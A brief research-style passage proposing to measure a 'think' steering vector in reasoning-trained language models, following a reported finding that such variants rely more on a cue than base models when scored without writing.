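When Kouwenhoven and colleagues scored reasoning variants without letting them write, the variants relied more heavily on the cue than base models did. It would be worth measuring the "think" vector in the same models. If it also moved the variants' answers further than the base models' answers, reasoning training would have strengthened the response to the verb, and any improvement in the variants' written answers would have come despite that stronger response.
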